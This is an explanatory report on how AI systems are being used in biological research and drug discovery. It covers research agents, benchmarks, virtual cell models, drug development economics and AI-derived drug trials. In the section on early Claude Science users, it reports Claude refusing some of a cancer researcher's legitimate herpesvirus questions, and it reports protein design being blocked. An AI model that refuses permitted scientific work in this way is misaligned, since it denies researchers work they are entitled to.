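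Scientists took decades to get from discovering CRISPR's odd repeats to using CRISPR for gene editing, and ART is still at the first stage. If Anthropic's agents and scientists find ART's function and turn it into a tool within a year or two, that will be much stronger evidence for Amodei's forecast than the search that found it.

### AI scientists that propose experiments

Other systems do more of the reasoning that leads from a question to an experiment. Robin, which the non-profit FutureHouse presented in 2025, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping the cells that support the retina to clear waste, proposed drugs to test and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. One of the drugs, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, helped cells in a dish to clear waste.

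This shows a useful choice of experiment. Ripasudil is an existing drug, so a good deal is already known about its safety, but trials would need to test whether it preserves sight.

In 2025, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His laboratory had spent years finding the answer and had published an important part of it in 2023, but not the full explanation. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first among its hypotheses. This was a success, but the 2023 publication made the remaining step smaller than it first appeared.

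Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis because his team had already done the experiments. A scientist who receives five plausible hypotheses without knowing the answer may have to test them all. The time saved depends on how often the AI system ranks the best one near the top, and we can't estimate that from a few successful cases.

### Questions with known answers

A benchmark gives a better idea of how often AI is right, because it includes the failures. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about real biological data. A typical question asks which gene researchers switched off in a group of cells, or which organ a sample came from. Claude can install software, consult public databases and use any method to answer.

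The questions ask about matters of record, such as which organ a sample came from, and avoid scientific conclusions that experts might dispute. Anthropic gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that works better in some patients than in others. In 2011 researchers reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond. A study a year later found no such effect in people with pre-diabetes, and a combined analysis of five groups of patients then found a smaller effect. Nobody could fairly mark an AI's answer about whether the variant predicts response as right or wrong.

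Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions. At least one expert solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.4% of the time on the questions experts solved and 23.5% of the time on the ones they didn't. Mythos Preview was right 30% of the time on the questions no expert solved.

Answering questions that a panel of experts all failed is impressive, but the way Anthropic sorted the questions exaggerates the AI's advantage. The experts score zero on the hard set by definition. If each of five experts has a 20% chance of solving a question, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Some questions therefore probably ended up in the hard set through bad luck, and a new panel might solve a few of them.

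Claude was also much less reliable on the hard questions. Anthropic ran each question five times. Among the questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it got 86% of the easier ones right in at least four of the five attempts, but only 44% of the hard ones. It got another 44% of the hard ones right only once or twice. Someone with a real research problem has no answer key to show which attempt is right. When Opus 4.6 was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

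Claude solved some problems by recognising patterns that the experts used databases or algorithms to find. A few months later, the agent that spotted the ART repeats did something similar. In other cases, Claude drew on what it had learned from a very large number of papers, where a person would have had to combine several databases. The benchmark shows skill at interpreting data, but people wrote all 99 questions, so it doesn't test whether Claude would have chosen questions worth asking.

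AI agents can also produce unreliable results simply because they lack the right tools. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several research agents to fetch virus sequences from a public database that virologists use to track outbreaks and develop tests. Even the strongest models did not do this consistently enough to build reliable datasets. When the team gave them a dedicated tool for using the database, accuracy rose to nearly 100% without any need for better models. Similar fixes elsewhere could quickly improve the results of existing AI.

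### What the first users of Claude Science report

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Science, a version of its agent with more than 60 ready-made connections to scientific tools and databases. In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists who had used it. At least two of them had early access from Anthropic, and all three plan to keep using it.

Stephen Francis, who studies brain cancer at the University of California, San Francisco, used it to find supporting evidence for his team's genetic results in obscure databases. It then suggested what to analyse next. Francis said its suggestions very often included the three ideas he already had in mind and a couple he had not thought of. Some led nowhere, but his team could find that out much sooner.

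This is mainly evidence that AI makes the work faster, with slight evidence that it also improves choices. An AI that suggests the same three ideas as an experienced scientist could be very valuable to a student or a small laboratory that doesn't have one. For Francis himself, the value is in the extra ideas, and he did not say how many of those proved useful.

Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle used Claude Science mainly to write reviews of the literature. It worked much faster than a person, covered far more papers and recorded where each fact came from. But it made occasional mistakes that his team had to look for, and it couldn't read papers behind paywalls. He also found that people were better at connecting distant ideas.

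Lecoq's more serious criticism was that the AI did not judge the quality of evidence well enough. A good reviewer gives more weight to a careful study than to several poor ones. He could get Claude to do some of this with instructions, but he thinks AI companies will have to train their models in scientific method. He said that scientists learn to question data, and that "doubting the next token" would be the equivalent for an AI.

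This weakness matters more as AI produces more hypotheses. If agents can write a hundred plausible proposals in a day and a laboratory can test only two a month, the laboratory needs help choosing which two to test. An agent that gives too much weight to a badly run study could lead the laboratory to spend weeks on a poor proposal.

Safety rules also limit what scientists can do with these models. Claude refused some of Francis's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours, although he said his work had nothing to do with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was blocking protein design in Claude Fable 5, then its most capable model, while it prepared a programme to give vetted scientists access. There is good reason for caution, because the skills that help to design a medicine could also help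 someone make a weapon. But scientists who could test these models on real problems may not be able to use the best ones.

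## Experiments, data and computer models of the cell

AI agents can now propose experiments far faster than laboratories can run them. Robots could help laboratories run more experiments, and better predictions could let researchers skip some. A cell model, often called a "virtual cell", is a program that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change.

### How long living things take

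Most of the times in this table come from McCarty and Asimov Press.

| What researchers wait for | Typical time |
|---|---|
| An *E. coli* bacterium to divide | 20 minutes |
| A human cell to divide | About a day |
| One round of a drug experiment in mice | At least 2 to 4 weeks |
| An outside company to test designed binders | 3 weeks |
| A new generation of mice | 2 to 3 months |
| A mouse to grow old | 2 to 3 years |
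| Alzheimer's disease to develop in a person | Several decades |

Laboratories can test unrelated ideas in parallel if they can pay for it, because a thousand dishes of cells take no longer to grow than one. McCarty puts the price of made-to-order DNA at about ten cents a letter, and a protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters. The DNA for a thousand such proteins would therefore cost about $300,000, not including the cost of making and testing the proteins. The price was $20 a letter in 2000, but by McCarty's account it stopped falling around 2020.

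Experiments can't run in parallel when each depends on the result of the one before. Asimov Press gives the example of cells that fail to grow, where the cause could be a badly prepared nutrient mix, an ingredient added at the wrong moment, a warm spot in the incubator or vibrations from construction next door. Each round of testing takes days and may rule out only one cause. Breeding is slow for a similar reason. Combining several altered genes in one mouse often means crossing animals over several generations, and four generations take eight months to a year. Editing all the genes in one embryo can avoid these crosses, and Amodei hopes AI will find this kind of shortcut more often.

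Some data are scarce and slow to collect. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to measure the lifespans of large numbers of primates. Even a laboratory that could afford a thousand monkeys would wait decades for the results.

### What robots can and cannot do

Automation works best when a laboratory repeats the same procedure many times. Plasmidsaurus, a company that reads the DNA of plasmids (small loops of DNA that biologists put into cells), returns results overnight for $15 each. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan puts its revenue at $40 million a year, or about 2.7 million plasmids if it sold nothing else. Before cheap checks like this, laboratories often worked with faulty plasmids and got worthless results. The company fixed that without advanced AI. Its founder knew how to run a cheap but awkward type of sequencing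 machine and automated a job that every laboratory had been doing for itself.

Commercial services can also handle large batches of proteins, such as Claude's 1,320 binder designs. A robotic system called PRANCE runs whole cycles of mutation and selection to improve a protein, with little human oversight. Researchers have used it to find more compact gene editors. PRANCE needs a goal that a machine can measure and a limited set of changes to try, so it can't help researchers who don't yet know what to measure.

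Kimmel thinks robots still struggle with most biological research because the work is full of small decisions based on faint signals. A factory robot repeats a fixed sequence of movements, but a biologist may have to hold a wriggling mouse pup or feel from a slight resistance that an electrode is in the wrong place. Kimmel says the human hand is still so complex that engineers can't reproduce anything like it. He expects that very capable AI, together with better hardware, could make self-running laboratories more realistic. Transformer estimates that robotics will need years, if not decades, to reach that point, even if it improves at a superhuman pace.

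If that is right, automation will speed up biological work that already resembles a production line, such as making proteins or growing standard cells, well before it speeds up work on animals.

### Why the existing data fall short

AI could also learn from past experiments. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, whom Transformer quotes, agrees that the drug industry has piles of data. But he says researchers don't know how to clean up and sort the data, or even whether that is possible. The article's writer, who trained as a neuroscientist, learned less than ten years ago to record surgical measurements in an ordinary paper notebook. If nobody wrote down the temperature of a room or the batch of a chemical, later analysis can't recover it.

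Data from patients are even harder to get. Mahajan, who works at the cancer company Noetik, says that a clinical trial may collect tumour samples but measure only the one or two markers its sponsors care about. The sponsors may then throw the samples away, or store them where outsiders can't easily get at them. But the company Artera AI used old samples from other companies' Phase III trials to build a test that predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to a hormone-blocking treatment, and the FDA authorised it. Mahajan would most like maps showing the location of every protein in a tumour, with several samples from the same tumour. He thinks nobody can make such maps today at a useful scale and an affordable price.

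Nintil compares drug discovery with self-driving cars. Engineers could train driving software on recordings from real cars and add realistic simulations because they understand the physics of driving. Biologists have no such simulator for the body. They can draw blood only so often, and they can't give people random chemicals just to train a model.

Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers have to infer how a treatment changes cells by comparing treated cells with similar untreated ones. Photographing living cells avoids this problem. The drug company Recursion used to stain cells with dyes, which usually meant killing them first. According to Mahajan, the company found that its AI models did just as well with images of unstained cells, so it can now follow living cells for days or weeks. The images show how cells look and move, but they don't directly show which genes are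 active.

### Buying and making new data

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the AI companies seeking drug data from biotechs, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed*, which summarises a report by The Information. Anthropic also hopes to sell Claude Science to those biotechs. Data from failed projects could be especially valuable because journals rarely publish it, but a biotech may not want to share it with a company that is setting up its own laboratory.

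Others are producing data on purpose. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, is building a Billion Cell Atlas that records how cells from more than 200 disease-related cell lines respond when researchers disable a gene. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps growing in the laboratory. Jory Bell, an investor at Playground Global, told Transformer that he now tends to favour companies with a new way of creating a dataset where no good one exists.

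Smaller datasets can also make some experiments unnecessary. To study a protein, biologists first have to get a cell to produce it, and they often spend weeks trying before they know whether it will. The non-profit Align to Innovate is measuring which proteins several kinds of microbe will produce, and wants to test more than a million. Asimov Press argues that a model that could predict the outcome would save decades of combined research time. Predicting whether a cell will produce a protein is a much narrower goal than simulating the cell, and the predictions are easier to check, so such a model may be useful sooner.

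### What goes into a cell model and what comes out

Most current cell models are trained on data from a type of experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers turn down one gene in each cell, often with a form of CRISPR called CRISPRi, which blocks a gene without cutting it. They then count the RNA molecules in each cell, which shows how active each of its genes was. Comparing these cells with untreated ones shows which other genes became more or less active.

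Deleting the same gene can affect some animals and not others. When researchers deleted the gene for Akt1, a protein involved in growth, about 40% of the mice died soon after birth and the rest looked entirely normal, according to McCarty. Cells often have other proteins that can compensate for a missing one, and a model of the cell has to learn when they will.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, set a typical task in its 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge. Models were given the gene activity of untreated cells from an unfamiliar cell line and a list of 300 genes. For each gene, they had to generate 400 simulated cells showing what researchers would measure if they turned that gene down.

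The simplest way to score a prediction is to measure its distance from the real result. If y is the measured activity of a gene and ŷ the predicted activity, the error over all the genes is

error = √ Σ(ŷ − y)²

This can give a useless model a good score. Turning down one gene typically causes a clear change in only a few dozen others, so a model that predicts no change will be right about thousands of genes. Scientists therefore also check whether a model identifies the genes that change most, whether it gets the direction and size of each change right, and whether its prediction for turning down one gene is closer to the real result for that gene than to the result for any other.

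### The comparison with simple formulas

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models, which are large neural networks. Five were foundation models, meaning they were first trained on a large general collection of cells, in some cases tens of millions.

The first test used an experiment that had boosted the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The team compared them with a formula that simply adds up the effects of the two genes:

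ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

For example, if a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 7 when gene A is boosted and 6 when gene B is boosted, the formula predicts 8 (5 + 2 + 1) when both are boosted. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, which used no data on boosted pairs.

The formula can't predict surprises, such as two genes that have a much bigger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. None of the models found surprising combinations better than a baseline that always predicted no change from untreated cells, even though this is the task where a neural network ought to be most useful.

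The second test asked about single genes that the models had never seen anyone turn down. Here the simplest baseline was the average response to all the genes in the training data. The team also built a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

where Y holds the measured activity of every gene in every experiment. G describes each measured gene with a short list of numbers, P does the same for each gene that researchers turned down, W is a small table that links the two, and b is each gene's average activity. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either the average or the linear model.

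The same linear model consistently beat everything else when its P was learned from experiments that turned genes down in a different cell line. Learning from a huge atlas of untreated cells gave only a small benefit over random numbers. A model apparently learns much more about interventions from a modest number of real ones than from millions of untreated cells.

The study covers only four datasets, and the team did not remove experiments in which the genetic change might have failed. They did ask the models' developers to check their code. Other groups reached similar results, including three Pfizer researchers in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025). *Systema* also found that simple averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets.

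### Newer tests

The result depends partly on the scoring method. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites recent benchmarks on which foundation models do better by some measures, and concludes that the "jury is still out".

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six prediction models with three simple baselines on unfamiliar cells, genes and chemicals. The more complex models did not consistently perform best. In a combined ranking for unfamiliar cells, two of them came first and second, and a simple additive model came third.

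Their detailed results show that a method can score well overall and still predict poorly. In one test on cells from new donors, all nine methods had a correlation above 0.9 with the real response, but only about 35% of their picks for the 50 most-changed genes were correct. In a test on new chemicals, two methods got the direction of change right about 81% of the time but predicted changes less than 30% as large as the real ones. Such predictions would be of little use to a drug developer who wanted to know whether a compound would shift a diseased cell far enough.

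Mao and colleagues' results also illustrate Lowe's complaint about messy data. Adding one dataset from an earlier study to the training material improved the predictions on all six measures, but adding another from the same study made all six worse. Adjusting the data first, using each study's untreated cells as a common reference, raised the share of changes predicted in the right direction from 57% to between 61% and 63%.

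### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute's annual contest is a stricter test, because nobody has seen the answers. For the 2025 contest, the institute reduced the activity of 300 genes in about 300,000 human stem cells and gave teams some of the results to train their models on. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that models were not yet consistently beating naive baselines on all measures. The winning team said that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat those baselines on two of the three measures, and it had fed simple averages into its own model. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a simple type of model from 1970 finished 15th.

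Some teams also found ways to raise their scores without predicting any biology. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that certain mathematical transformations could make random data score better than the top models.

In 2026 the Arc Institute used six measures instead of three and made the task harder. *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (Arc Institute, 2026) explains that teams had to predict responses in six cell lines without seeing any treated cells from those lines, though they could train on any other data they had. The new task is closer to what biologists need, since many important cells, such as rare types or diseased tissue, won't grow properly in a dish.

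A score of 0 means a model did no better than predicting the average response for every gene, and 1 means it did as well as a repeat of the real experiment. The scores below come from DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) and from *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) by Wang, Yuan and colleagues, who entered a model built largely by AI agents. The median is from the practice round, and the other scores are from the final.

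| Entry | Score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| Median team | 0.07 | Various |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.22 | AI agents using public data |
| X-team (third) | 0.33 | Foundation model combined with earlier experiments |
| FlowState (second) | 0.33 | Specialised modules using 222 public datasets |
| Illumina (first) | 0.44 | Statistical methods using its own atlas |

DeepTech深科技 reports that the top five teams all started with results from real experiments in other cells and adjusted them to fit the new cells. They could do this because researchers had already turned down 298 of the 300 genes in two common cell lines. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second without a laboratory or a ready-made foundation model. The team worked hard to make data from 128 studies comparable, so the messiness Lowe describes can be at least partly fixed.

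Illumina (2026) credits its atlas for its win. Its lead of about 0.1 suggests that more data help, but the contest can't show how much of the lead came from the data and how much from the method. Every team would have to train on the same data to separate the two.

The Arc Institute's analysis, as reported by DeepTech深科技, found that the models predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. In real experiments, the responses of different cell lines to the same change had a similarity of only 0.55, while the ten best models in the practice round predicted 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically altered the activity of 22 to 44 others in a real cell, but Illumina's model predicted about 500.

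The 2025 finding therefore still largely holds. The best entries now clearly beat the average response, but they did it by reusing measurements from other cells, much like the linear model that won Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' comparison. X-team's foundation model learned from more than 37 million cells and still needed results from earlier experiments and a statistical correction. David Burke, one of the institute's AI advisers, said that current models don't yet add much to what scientists can learn by looking up a measurement in another cell line. The two contests don't show how fast the field is improving, because the task and the scoring both changed.

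### Why so much depends on prediction

Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, which makes about 200 million possible pairs. Testing every pair in one cell type would take 200 billion cells at 1,000 cells per pair, as in the 2025 contest's data. A billion cells would cover 0.5 per cent of that. Drugs, doses and combinations of three genes would add far more, so laboratories will never test everything.

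A model that could reliably predict the effects of untested interventions would let researchers search those 200 million pairs on a computer and test only the most promising few. This would remove whole rounds of experiments and the waiting they involve, as the rapid path requires. A model that only interpolates between similar experiments would still save money and help researchers decide what to test first. But it would be least reliable for unusual cells and new kinds of treatment, where researchers most need predictions. Most of the 2026 winners are models of this kind.

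Even an excellent cell model would describe only a cell in a dish. Researchers would still have to find out what happens in a whole body, where cells affect one another and a drug has to reach them.

Optimists reply that better-chosen experiments would reduce how much data AI needs. The search for antibiotics offers some support. Nintil quotes a 2022 commentary by Scannell and colleagues, which found that testing a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 was more productive than screening about ten million against single bacterial proteins around 2000. This may be partly because earlier researchers had already found the easiest drugs. The success of the linear model trained on real interventions also supports the optimists' claim, since the right kind of data mattered more than the amount.

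Wang and colleagues' contest entry is a small test of how far AI agents can get when real results are scarce. The organisers scored only two practice entries a day, so the agents built their own stand-in for the official scoring and ran 4,550 computer experiments against it over 34 days. The stand-in's scores initially had a correlation of 0.24 with the official ones. The agents rebuilt it whenever the two disagreed, and the correlation rose to about 0.8. Over the same period, their practice score rose from 0.10 to 0.23, at a cost of about $7,700.

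This supports the optimists, because 47 official results were enough to guide thousands of cheap trials. But the agents got those results within a day or so. If each round were a three-week mouse experiment, 47 rounds in a row would take almost three years. The agents also needed some help spotting problems. Their largest gain came after a human researcher noticed that one of the six measures had been stuck at zero.

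## Choosing what to treat, and how medicines made with AI have fared

Research tools have become far cheaper before without making drugs cheaper to develop. From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years, falling about 80-fold in total. Jack Scannell and three colleagues described the decline in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, and named it Eroom's law. Dattani and Trefethen explain that the name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

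Scannell's team estimated that new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. Automated screening then cut the cost of testing a compound against a protein tenfold. According to an essay by Markov Bio, reading a human genome cost between $5,000 and $50,000 in 2010 and 2011, and close to $100 by 2022. The essay nonetheless calls the period one of stagnation in medicine, because so little of the progress in basic biology had reached patients.

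Scannell's team offered several explanations, which could all be true at once. A new drug has to improve on every older one, including cheap generics. Regulators tighten their rules after each scandal and rarely loosen them. Companies with plenty of money hired more people than they needed. The industry also relied too heavily on brute force, expecting that testing more molecules against more proteins would produce more medicines.

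The decline stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that output per dollar had begun to rise. They suggested several reasons, including better genetic evidence about which targets matter in people and a move towards rare diseases. The recovery is small compared with the 80-fold fall, and it did not come from a lasting improvement in clinical success rates, which have declined since.

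### Why a better test can beat more candidates

Scannell and Jim Bosley proposed an answer to the puzzle in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Drug projects depend on tests in stand-ins for patients, such as cells in a dish or sick mice. Predictive validity is how closely a test's results match those in people. If it is low, a company can test millions of molecules and still send mostly the wrong ones into trials.

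Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate drugs would work in patients. A laboratory test passes 8 of those 10, but wrongly passes 20% of the other 990. That leaves 206 candidates, of which 8 work. If a company can afford 20 human trials and picks from the 206 at random, it can expect 0.8 successes.

Starting with 10,000 candidates doesn't help. 2,060 pass and 80 of them work, so 20 trials still produce 0.8 successes on average. But if a better test wrongly passes only 10% of the candidates that don't work, 107 of the original 1,000 pass, 8 of them work, and 20 trials produce 1.5 successes on average.

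Real tests usually give a score instead of a pass or a fail, so a larger search does help somewhat, because the company can take the candidate with the very best score. If scores and true effects both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of that candidate is

quality = r × m(N)

r is the correlation between the test and results in patients, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The other factor, m(N), is how far the best of N scores typically lies above the average. It is about 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.38 for 100,000. The table shows the expected quality, also in standard deviations.

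| Candidates tested | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.32 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

A company that tests 1,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.4 gains more by raising the correlation to 0.5 than by testing ten times as many. A company that starts at 0.3 would need about 100 times as many candidates to match the gain from a 0.1 increase in the correlation. Using a more detailed model, Scannell and Bosley similarly found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a tenfold or even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates. With a poor test, a larger search mostly finds more molecules that score well on the test but don't work.

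The example has limits. Few laboratory tests have a known correlation with results in patients, since most of the molecules that fail them never reach a patient. The example also assumes a bell curve. If a few rare molecules are far better than the rest, a large search is worth more than the table suggests.

Aurora's search for cystic fibrosis drugs was large and used a good test, which measured each compound's effect on the channel whose failure causes the disease. Nobody has a test in cells or mice that is nearly as good for Alzheimer's disease. Scannell and Bosley suspect that Eroom's law arises partly because good tests lead to good drugs, which become cheap generics, and companies then move on to diseases with worse tests.

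### More molecules or better targets

A company moves down the table if it uses AI to design more molecules, and to the right if it uses AI to predict results in patients. The protein-design tools in the experiments by Anthropic and OpenAI mostly move a company down.

The choice of target matters so much because every molecule aimed at it shares the risk that the target doesn't drive the disease. Suppose only one target in four does. Three in four molecules would then fail in Phase II, even if they were all perfect and had no side effects. If AI raised the share of good targets to one in two, twice as many molecules would succeed without chemists having to make more of them. AlphaFold's record is consistent with this, since its many new protein structures did not visibly increase early drug testing.

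It is less clear where AI would get the information to choose better. Human genetics is one source, because people born with a more or less active version of a protein show roughly what a drug that targets it would do. Dattani and Trefethen see particular promise in rare diseases, which more often have a single cause, such as one faulty gene. About 5% of people have a rare disease. But the usual consumer gene tests miss most of the rare mutations that cause these diseases, because they read only a small fraction of the genome, at places where people commonly differ. Someone would first have to collect much fuller genetic data.

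AI could also look for new uses for old drugs, many of which are cheap. Trefethen says that whenever someone finds a new use for an old drug, he wonders why nobody thought of it earlier. Amodei makes roughly the same point about CRISPR. Dattani cautions that a search through health records for every combination of drug and disease soon reaches drugs that too few patients take to tell a real benefit from chance.

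### Early discovery has become faster

Scientists at seven drug companies, including Novartis, Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, told Reuters in November 2026 that AI had cut the time to produce new molecules and get them into human trials by as much as half (Ya Libnan, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says*, 2026).

| Company | What it says has changed |
|---|---|
| Novartis | Project start to drug candidate takes 18 to 24 months instead of 3 years |
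| Novo Nordisk | 3 rounds of design, manufacture and testing instead of about 8, each taking 4 weeks instead of 8 |
| Sanofi | Saved at least a year on an asthma drug by skipping a study to choose the dose |

Novo Nordisk's figures are the most striking. This part of the work went from eight rounds of eight weeks (64 weeks) to three rounds of four weeks (12 weeks), making it about five times as fast. More than half of that gain comes from needing fewer rounds, an improvement that Amdahl's law leaves out. The drop in rounds suggests that AI is already helping chemists choose what to make next.

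The effect on total development time is much smaller. Novartis has saved 12 to 18 months. Its chief executive says developing a drug takes 12 years on average, so the saving speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.09 to 1.14. Sanofi's head of computational research expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20 to 25% within two years and perhaps by half within five, across more than 100 programmes. He thinks this may take longer for diseases where the company has less data of its own.

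These are the companies' own figures, and their scientists presumably chose examples that had gone well. The companies give no comparison with similar projects done without AI. Some also claim that AI led them to better choices, which would matter more than speed, but only trials can show whether the choices were good. Novartis says AI helped it find five targets for kidney disease that it has made a priority, and Bristol Myers Squibb says it would not have developed one of its sickle cell drugs without AI.

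### Less testing in the patents

Patents give outsiders a view of what companies know about their molecules when they claim them. In a 2025 study in *Science*, the law professors Janet Freilich and Arti Rai examined 77 patents on drug compounds from companies that present themselves as AI drug developers. They matched each patent with one filed within two years of it by an ordinary company that used the same law firm and was in the same official size class. IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation?* (2025) gives their results.

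| What the patents disclose | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any test in living animals | 23% | 47% |
| Average number of compounds tested in animals | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Tests of how the body handles the drug, or of its toxicity | 12% | 26% |
| A specific formulation of the drug | 1% | 14% |

Freilich and Rai worry that these companies patent molecules too early. An early patent could discourage rivals from working on a molecule, while the owner struggles to find a partner because it has so little evidence to show. The result could be that nobody develops the drug.

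Rose Hughes disputes this in her reply on IPKat, a blog on patent law. Patent offices do not require animal tests, and more than half of the ordinary patents had none either. Small companies commonly file early to attract investors. A company may also hold back results to use in later patents on a dose or a formulation. A partner considering buying a licence will ask to see the unpublished data anyway.

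Hughes is right that a patent is a poor record of what a company has tested. Her point about small companies is weaker, because Freilich and Rai compared companies in the same size class, though these classes are broad. The difference in disclosure is therefore real, but it has at least two plausible causes. AI companies may lack the money and staff for animal work, or they may have other evidence that they trust more. The second would not be a problem if that evidence predicted results in people better than tests in mice do. Freilich and Rai also acknowledge that they could not tell how much AI the ordinary companies had used.

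In *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs*, Freilich and Rai (2026) see signs of scientific progress in such patents, along with new legal problems. Rai has also presented a preliminary analysis in which the average AI-generated drug was no more novel than the drugs it was compared with. If that result holds, AI has so far mostly helped chemists search faster among familiar kinds of compounds.

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

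According to Transformer, no drug labelled "AI-discovered" had reached the market by August 2026. The label has no agreed definition, so the count depends on the definition used. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* distinguishes between molecules AI designed from scratch, molecules it helped to improve, and old drugs for which it found a new use.

Baricitinib belongs in the last group. Incyte developed it and Eli Lilly licensed it as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. BenevolentAI then used AI to search the medical literature and maps of how drugs and proteins interact, and suggested it might work against COVID by making it harder for the virus to enter cells. Trials supported its use, and regulators authorised it for emergency use. AI was useful here for choosing the drug, and patients benefited quickly because the drug already existed.

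The number of AI-enabled drug candidates is growing slowly. In March 2026 a team that included Waqas Haque of the University of Chicago counted 129 at 69 companies, up from about 117 eight months earlier. Most were at an early stage. Haque told Reuters he expects a sharp rise within three years. He doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often than others, and doesn't think regulators will approve them sooner.

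The best-known figures on success come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 compounds that had finished Phase I succeeded, or about 87%, as did 4 of the 10 that had finished Phase II.

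| Phase | AI-discovered drugs | Plausible range (95%) | All drugs, 2014 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 87% (21 of 24) | 68 to 97% | 47% |
| Phase II | 40% (4 of 10) | 12 to 74% | 28% |

The Phase I result is too good to be luck. AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which would be a gain. But the count also includes old drugs with new uses, which people had already taken safely. Companies that need good news for their investors may also be slower to drop a drug after Phase I than a large company with many other drugs to choose from.

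The Phase II success rate of AI-discovered drugs could be anywhere from below average to far above it. If these drugs kept their Phase I rate and did as well as other drugs in Phase III and regulatory review, a Phase II rate of 40% would bring 17.7% of them to approval and a rate of 12% would bring 5.3%, compared with 6.7% for all drugs. Two dozen Phase II results would probably be enough to detect a doubling of the usual 28% rate, but it would take more than 100 to distinguish a true rate of 40% from the usual one.

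The high success rate in Phase I and the ordinary one in Phase II may mean that AI improves molecules but not the choice of targets. That's a reasonable guess, but ten drugs are too few to establish it.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test of whether AI can choose a drug target. In this disease, scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Insilico Medicine used an AI system called PandaOmics to look for targets in molecular data from patients' tissue, and it ranked TNIK first among the kinases, a family of signalling proteins. A second system, Chemistry42, ran 30 generative models in parallel to propose molecules that would block TNIK, according to the law firm Steptoe's account of a paper by the company's scientists. Rentosertib had the best properties of the molecules proposed.

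This stage took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The drug entered Phase I in 2021.

The Phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to 12 weeks on a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of the drug, with 17 or 18 people in each group. The main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It normally falls as the disease advances. Xu and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest single dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

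That difference is encouraging, and larger doses tended to do better, as you would expect if the effect were real. But the groups were tiny, and the plausible ranges overlap a good deal, running from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026) adds that 16 of the 71 patients dropped out, and that 12 weeks is too short to judge the long-term effect on a disease that lasts for years. The researchers said only that the result deserved further study.

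Rentosertib entered Phase III in July 2026. By then it had spent about five years in human trials, more than three times as long as the discovery stage took. If it succeeds, it will be the first good evidence that AI can pick a target that matters in patients. But one success would not show how often AI picks the right target.

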